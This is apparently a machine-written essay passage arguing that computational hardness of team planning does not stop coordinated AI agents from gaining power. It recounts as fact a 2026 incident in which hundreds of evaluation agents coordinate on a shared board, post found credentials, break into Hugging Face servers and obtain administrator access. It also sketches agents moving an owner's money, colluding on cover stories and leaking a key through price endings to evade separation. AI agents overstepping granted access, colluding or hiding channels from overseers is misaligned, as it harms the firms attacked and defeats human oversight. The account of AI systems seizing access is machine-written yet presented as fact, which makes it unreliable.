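The next morning, the agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer chose to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board during its active periods, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work from the newcomer, either directly or through other agents.

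No agent directed the whole effort. One coordinator made about 20% of the assignments at first but about 5% by July 11, when other agents took over organizing the attack and assigned participants to separate lines of work.

The agents also worked out rules for sharing resources. They posted "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and they named an owner for some shared files. When one such file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, another agent looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown and restored the file after nobody objected. The owner later thanked the agent.

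Agents often arrived at these rules by trial and imitation. One agent set up a mailbox for replies, but no other agent used it. Another agent set one up about five hours later, and it slowly filled. A third saw one of the later mailboxes, copied the format, and eventually had 124 entries in its own. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 posted keys for doing so.

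Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. METR noticed no agents that left the shared work to others. Many agents behaved as though they had a team reward, though no one has shown that they were optimizing one.

Coordination also broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when none replied. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a "HOLD". Agents repeatedly mispredicted when their systems would reset. Much of the project rested on a false belief about how OpenAI would score the agents. The group never corrected it, much like the debating teams that held on to a wrong view of a problem. By July 13 the agents had not found the general method they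 were looking for. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that no single agent could have, but finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

On July 10, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them. Early the next day it found a way to read data from the company's servers, and another agent confirmed the result. Hundreds then left other projects to join the attack, and within hours a third agent had gained deeper access. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Many of the agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

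### Why poor coordination did not stop them

These agents began with separate tasks and no shared plan, duplicated work and misunderstood their situation, but they still gained access that no one had given them. Nobody had computed an optimal joint policy for them. The incident is therefore a counterexample to any claim that agents must plan together optimally before they can coordinate on a large scale or acquire access.

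This was possible because most breakthroughs needed only one agent at a time, and the board then made the result available to everyone. One success was enough, so having hundreds of agents try made success more likely, even if copies of one model tend to try similar things. Other agents could also check a discovery, since a credential either works or doesn't. A debating team has no such test and has to settle on one answer, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how well a group can search for access.

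The board also removed the difficulty the models had in the cat-and-dog game. Two copies of a model may not agree on an arbitrary signal in advance, but a new agent could read earlier messages on the board and follow the established format. METR observed that agents often understood very terse messages immediately, and suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

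The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those that OpenAI launched, but agents that were there when the attack began usually took part, so coordination wasn't the main obstacle to joining. Preventing agents from finding one another would have protected Hugging Face far more than the difficulty of planning together did.

The agents' values provided little protection either. Thorstad takes comfort in how well language models understand morality, and many of these agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. METR found one agent that refused to take part and another that limited its actions for ethical reasons, but such scruples rarely changed the agents' behavior. This evidence comes from a research model in a hacking test, so it may not apply to the models that companies sell for ordinary work.

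### Whether it was power-seeking

One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Whether it was a warning about power-seeking depends on the definition. By the broad definition used so far, the agents sought power when they took credentials and extended their access to Hugging Face's systems. By July 13 they had also obtained administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal systems, though METR doesn't know whether the agents used those credentials.

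A stricter definition would require the agents to want power for purposes of their own, beyond passing the evaluation. METR's evidence doesn't show this. METR had AI agents classify the reasons for joining the attack that 100 participants gave during the busiest hour. Participants could have more than one reason: 97 cited information about the scoring system, 89 cited task solutions or records of earlier runs, 66 cited shared infrastructure or credentials, and only 21 cited helping other agents. When the classifier had to pick one main motive for each participant, it chose understanding the scoring system for about 60% of them.

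That motive fits instrumental convergence, since these agents acquired access as a means to another end. But they were all trying to pass the same kind of test. Showing convergence would require agents with different kinds of task, such as the retailer's, to seek similar access.

The agents were also not clearly a team in the theorem's sense, since they did not share one reward and each ran in its own evaluation. A researcher at OpenAI told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments so readily. METR did not investigate this, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the cooperation came from training rather than the situation.

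METR's evidence has other weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

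Earlier in the year, METR had studied the capabilities, alignment and monitoring of a broader set of systems for its Frontier Risk Report. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without people knowing.

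This is a judgement about what agents could begin, and it does not establish that they had begun it. The July incident came close in one respect, because the agents pursued a collective project that nobody had authorized. But they did so within evaluations that OpenAI had started, and the attack faded once many of those runs ended.

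## Whether falling short of the best plan protects people

Intractability protects people only if the plans a team can find are too weak to harm them, and a plan can be far from optimal without being that weak. A defender of the intractability argument could say that the attack on Hugging Face is only one incident and proves little, but that is not enough to support step 5.

### The case for hardness as protection

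The fullest published argument that hardness protects people is Keith Adams's Pebblebed essay, which is about AI in general and doesn't discuss teams. Adams argues that nobody can prove anything about the limits of "intelligence" because the word, unlike hardness, has no technical definition. A hardness result covers every possible method of solving a problem, however clever its inventor.

Adams concludes that people could deliberately confine AI systems behind hard problems, much as cryptographers use hard problems to design codes. Even if nobody does this, he expects that AI systems will probably run into hard problems, because these "occur often enough in organic settings". He adds that anyone who wants extreme measures against AI, such as banning whole branches of research, should have a formal argument at least as rigorous as complexity theory. He concedes that he has no exact way to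 apply cryptography's methods to AI safety.

The argument about teams has a firmer basis than Adams's in one respect, because his main examples are NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest delivery route, and nobody has proved that these lack fast methods. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that some NP-complete puzzles take exponential time in the worst case. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that hundreds of studies rely on the conjecture and that the researchers who proposed it were helping to organize an independent review. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an alternative 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted in November.

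These results don't settle whether P equals NP, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) points out. They also don't affect the proof that P and NEXP differ, which the theorem about teams relies on. Other conjectures about hardness may be gaining support. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now thinks a proof of P ≠ NP itself may not be far off.

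Faster computers won't make exact planning feasible either. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computing power, including gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. At that rate, if brute-force search could plan five steps of the smallest two-agent problem today, planning a sixth step would become possible in about 19 years, and a seventh about 39 years after that.

### Good plans without proof that they are best

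On March 18, 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. A delivery firm could have used it that day. By June 2003, other researchers knew that no other route could be more than 0.01% shorter. In May 2004, according to Eurasia Review, they proved that no shorter route existed, after using the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that someone who faces a single instance of a hard problem can exploit its regularities, accept an approximation or avoid the problem. Its conclusion that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI systems can do is too strong, because encryption relies on computational hardness.

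*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes every step of a longer argument: AI systems face hard problems, so the best system can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, so it gains only slightly more, so its effect on the world is small. For example, the essay notes that people often change a hard problem into an easy one. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines painted on the floor, and agents that each have different information can start a shared record.

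A defender can object that delivery routes favor the critics as an example because they involve one planner with complete information, whereas no fast method can guarantee even a near-optimal policy for every team. One commenter on the forum post also argues that approximations accumulate uncertainty, and another that even clever search means trying possibilities, whose number explodes. The post's author replies that people design processors and engines without trying every design. These arguments show that distance from the optimum is the wrong measure of danger, though not that good plans for seizing power are easy to find.

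### Organizations and chess players under the same limits

The Dec-POMDP model can also describe teams of people. A company's sales office and warehouse have different information but serve one objective, as do a government's ministries. Their joint planning problems are just as intractable in general, yet firms dominate markets and states conquer their neighbours using budgets, routines and chains of command that nobody has proved optimal.

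The danger from a team of AI agents therefore depends on how well the team plans compared with the people who might stop it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson, who writes that robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution. *From AGI to ASI* lists advantages that software has over people, including that developers can copy an agent with its memories and that agents can share experience in far more detail than people can in meetings. Both reduce the differences in information between team members that make team planning hard, so a team of agents may face an easier problem than a human organization of the same size.

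In board games, one side can have a large advantage even when both face a hard problem. On boards of unlimited size, chess and Go are at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so it doesn't fall into a complexity class, but nobody can search all its possible games. Even so, programs far outplay people. In 2016, the chess program Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, had peaked at about 2882. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, this gap implies that Komodo would win about 94% of games and, because small advantages accumulate, 99.8% of five-game matches.

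Chess favours machines, though, because its rules are known, neither player has private information, and a program can play millions of practice games without risk. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that many practical tasks contain uncertainty that no amount of skill can remove, so even very capable AI may not do much better than human experts. The retailer's team cannot practise against the owner's actual bank.

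A small advantage also accumulates only if the player can survive a loss. Suppose a plan to take over the firm's accounts has 20 steps, each of which succeeds 94% of the time, and the owner shuts the team down after any failure. The plan then works 29% of the time. So the chess comparison applies best to gradual acquisition, in which a refused request does the team little harm and it can try again. A team that is no better than human experts may still be unsafe, since human experts also commit fraud.

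### The same limit on useful work

Owners use teams of agents because the agents coordinate well enough to be worth the expense. A limit on planning would protect people without making the team useless only if it left the team able to plan well enough to do its job but not well enough to gain power.

That gap may not protect the retailer, because timing a price cut to match a delivery takes much closer coordination than asking for a higher spending limit. A team too poorly coordinated to make the request would already have failed at its job. The gap is more likely to protect against an attempt to seize all the firm's accounts if this takes several joint steps and the ordinary work takes only one, since each extra coordination point makes the search much longer.

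Commercial pressure also works against any such limit. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that a shipping company that removed the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning would have a major advantage over its rivals, because profit margins in shipping are only a few percent. Owners therefore have good reason to pay for better coordination and to replace teams that lack it. After a few years, the teams still in use will tend to be those least limited by poor planning.

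### Harm from plans that fail

In the Dec-POMDP model, miscoordination lowers the team's own reward. It can also harm people whose losses are not part of that reward.

Suppose two of the retailer's agents try to move the firm's money to an account they control. One must change the bank details and the other must approve the change. If only one acts, the bank freezes the firm's account, and staff and suppliers go unpaid. Each agent does its part with probability p, independently of the other.

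| Reliability of each agent (p) | Both act and the money moves | Only one acts and the account freezes | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Very poor coordination makes both kinds of harm unlikely. At 50% coordination, the team usually fails to take the money, but three-quarters of its attempts still hurt someone. As agents improve from very poor to mediocre, failed attempts become more common before they become rarer.

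Training can teach a team to avoid attempts that often fail, as in the climbing game, but only if failure lowers the team's reward. If the owner scores the agents on this month's sales, leaving suppliers unpaid may not affect the score.

Teams can also do damage without any plan to gain power, as with the unethical proposals in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Two purchasing agents that don't know about each other's orders might buy the same stock twice and leave the firm unable to pay its rent. Better coordination would protect against harms like these.

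### What makes a code hard to break

Cryptography is the best evidence for Adams's position, because people already rely on hard problems to protect their money and secrets. But most of the features that make hardness useful in encryption are missing from a team's planning problem.

A typical encryption key is a random string of 128 bits. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such strings, so trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Because the key is random, almost every key is as hard to guess as any other. By contrast, a firm's planning problems are not a random sample of the hard cases in the theorem about teams.

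With a good cipher, decrypting a message with a key that has one wrong bit also gives a result that looks as meaningless as one from a completely wrong key, so an attacker cannot improve a guess step by step. Plans, however, usually allow partial success. A team that wanted ten servers and rented six has gained most of what it wanted.

Encryption hinders only outsiders, because the data's owner holds the key and can read the data immediately. Poor coordination has no equivalent of a key, so it hampers the retailer's agents in their ordinary work as much as in any attempt to gain power.

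Attackers often find a way round these advantages. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes how the US National Security Agency planted bugs in computers it intercepted in the post, tapped cables between data centres and stole keys. It concludes that the difficulty of the mathematics is often among the least important factors in a system's security. In the forum discussion of *10 quick takes about AGI*, the post's author accepts that even a superintelligence may be unable to break some codes, but doubts that this would limit it much in practice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to break any encryption to get their first credentials, because one of them found some that worked.

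The mathematics behind a code can also turn out to be weak, because most codes are only conjectured to be hard to break. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview greatly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* adds that the model worked largely on its own in a multi-agent system, at a cost of roughly $100,000 per attack. A team of agents can therefore make progress on problems that experts designed to be hard.

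The table compares some of the retailer's agents' possible routes to power with code-breaking.

| Route to power | Hard in the typical case? | Is partial success useful? | Ways round |
|---|---|---|---|
| forging the owner's digital signature | yes | no | stealing the signing key or tricking the owner into signing |
| guessing a long random password | yes | no | finding where someone saved it |
| acting at the same moment without communicating | only if the right actions are secret and unpredictable | no | finding a way to communicate |
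| persuading the owner to raise a spending limit | no | yes | none needed |
| renting spare servers | no | yes | none needed |

Signatures and random passwords fit Adams's idea of boxes built from hard problems. They are useful protection, but they would stop a single agent just as well as a team. In the table, only the route that requires simultaneous action is hard because of coordination, and it stays hard only while the agents cannot communicate.

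### Keeping agents apart

An owner could try to create that kind of difficulty by giving agents separate information, tools and communication channels. Separation makes planning harder in the worst case, but the team's actual problem might still be easy, so the owner can't rely on the difficulty alone. Even then, separation stops an agent that finds a password from passing it on, and it lets the owner check agents' accounts against each other.

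Suppose two agents are hiding a purchase and their accounts conflict on 5% of the questions the owner might ask. If the owner separates them and asks both the same sixty randomly chosen questions, the answers would expose a conflict about 95% of the time. Separate questioning works less well if the agents agreed on a story beforehand, or if they are copies of one model that invent the same story independently.

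How much separation harms a team's performance depends on the task. The two rescuers and the simulated evacuation team of Al-Husseini and colleagues did far worse without contact, but in the firefighting problem even intermittent contact did not help.

Separation can even help with some kinds of search. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* describes a team of 64 agents, most of which were not told which approach looked most promising, to encourage independent thinking. Other agents then tried to find faults in each candidate proof. This is encouraging for an owner who wants to keep agents apart without losing performance. But while separation can stop an agent that finds a usable password from telling the others, it does not make the discovery less likely. If 64 isolated agents each have an independent 5% chance of finding one, at least one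 will succeed about 96% of the time.

All this depends on the agents staying separated, and the July 2026 agents were also supposed to be isolated. The owner has to block more than the obvious channels. If the pricing agent can end each price in 97 or 99 cents, and another agent can see the prices, 100 products can carry 100 bits a day, so a 128-bit key would take two days to send. The agents would first need to agree on a code, which language models often fail to do without communicating, but training them together could give them one.

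Agents with a shared reward would also gain the most from a hidden channel when separation hurts their performance most. In the rescue example, the owner loses 6 points by separating the rescuers, who would gain the same 6 points by evading the separation. An owner who scores the agents only on results therefore rewards them for defeating the safeguard.

Checking that no hidden channel exists can also be hard. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that no general method can decide or certify whether an agent is safe once it has tools and external memory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that checking some properties of an agent is PSPACE-hard in fixed, finite environments, but notes that this does not make every property hard to check. The PSPACE-hardness result, like the theorem about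 teams, describes the worst case, which an owner can avoid by choosing a system that is easy to inspect.

For example, the owner could run the agents on separate machines with no shared network, files or customers, and have a person carry approved information between them. This setup is much easier to check than rules about what agents may write in a shared log. But it is slow, and the owner loses most of the coordination they wanted from a team.
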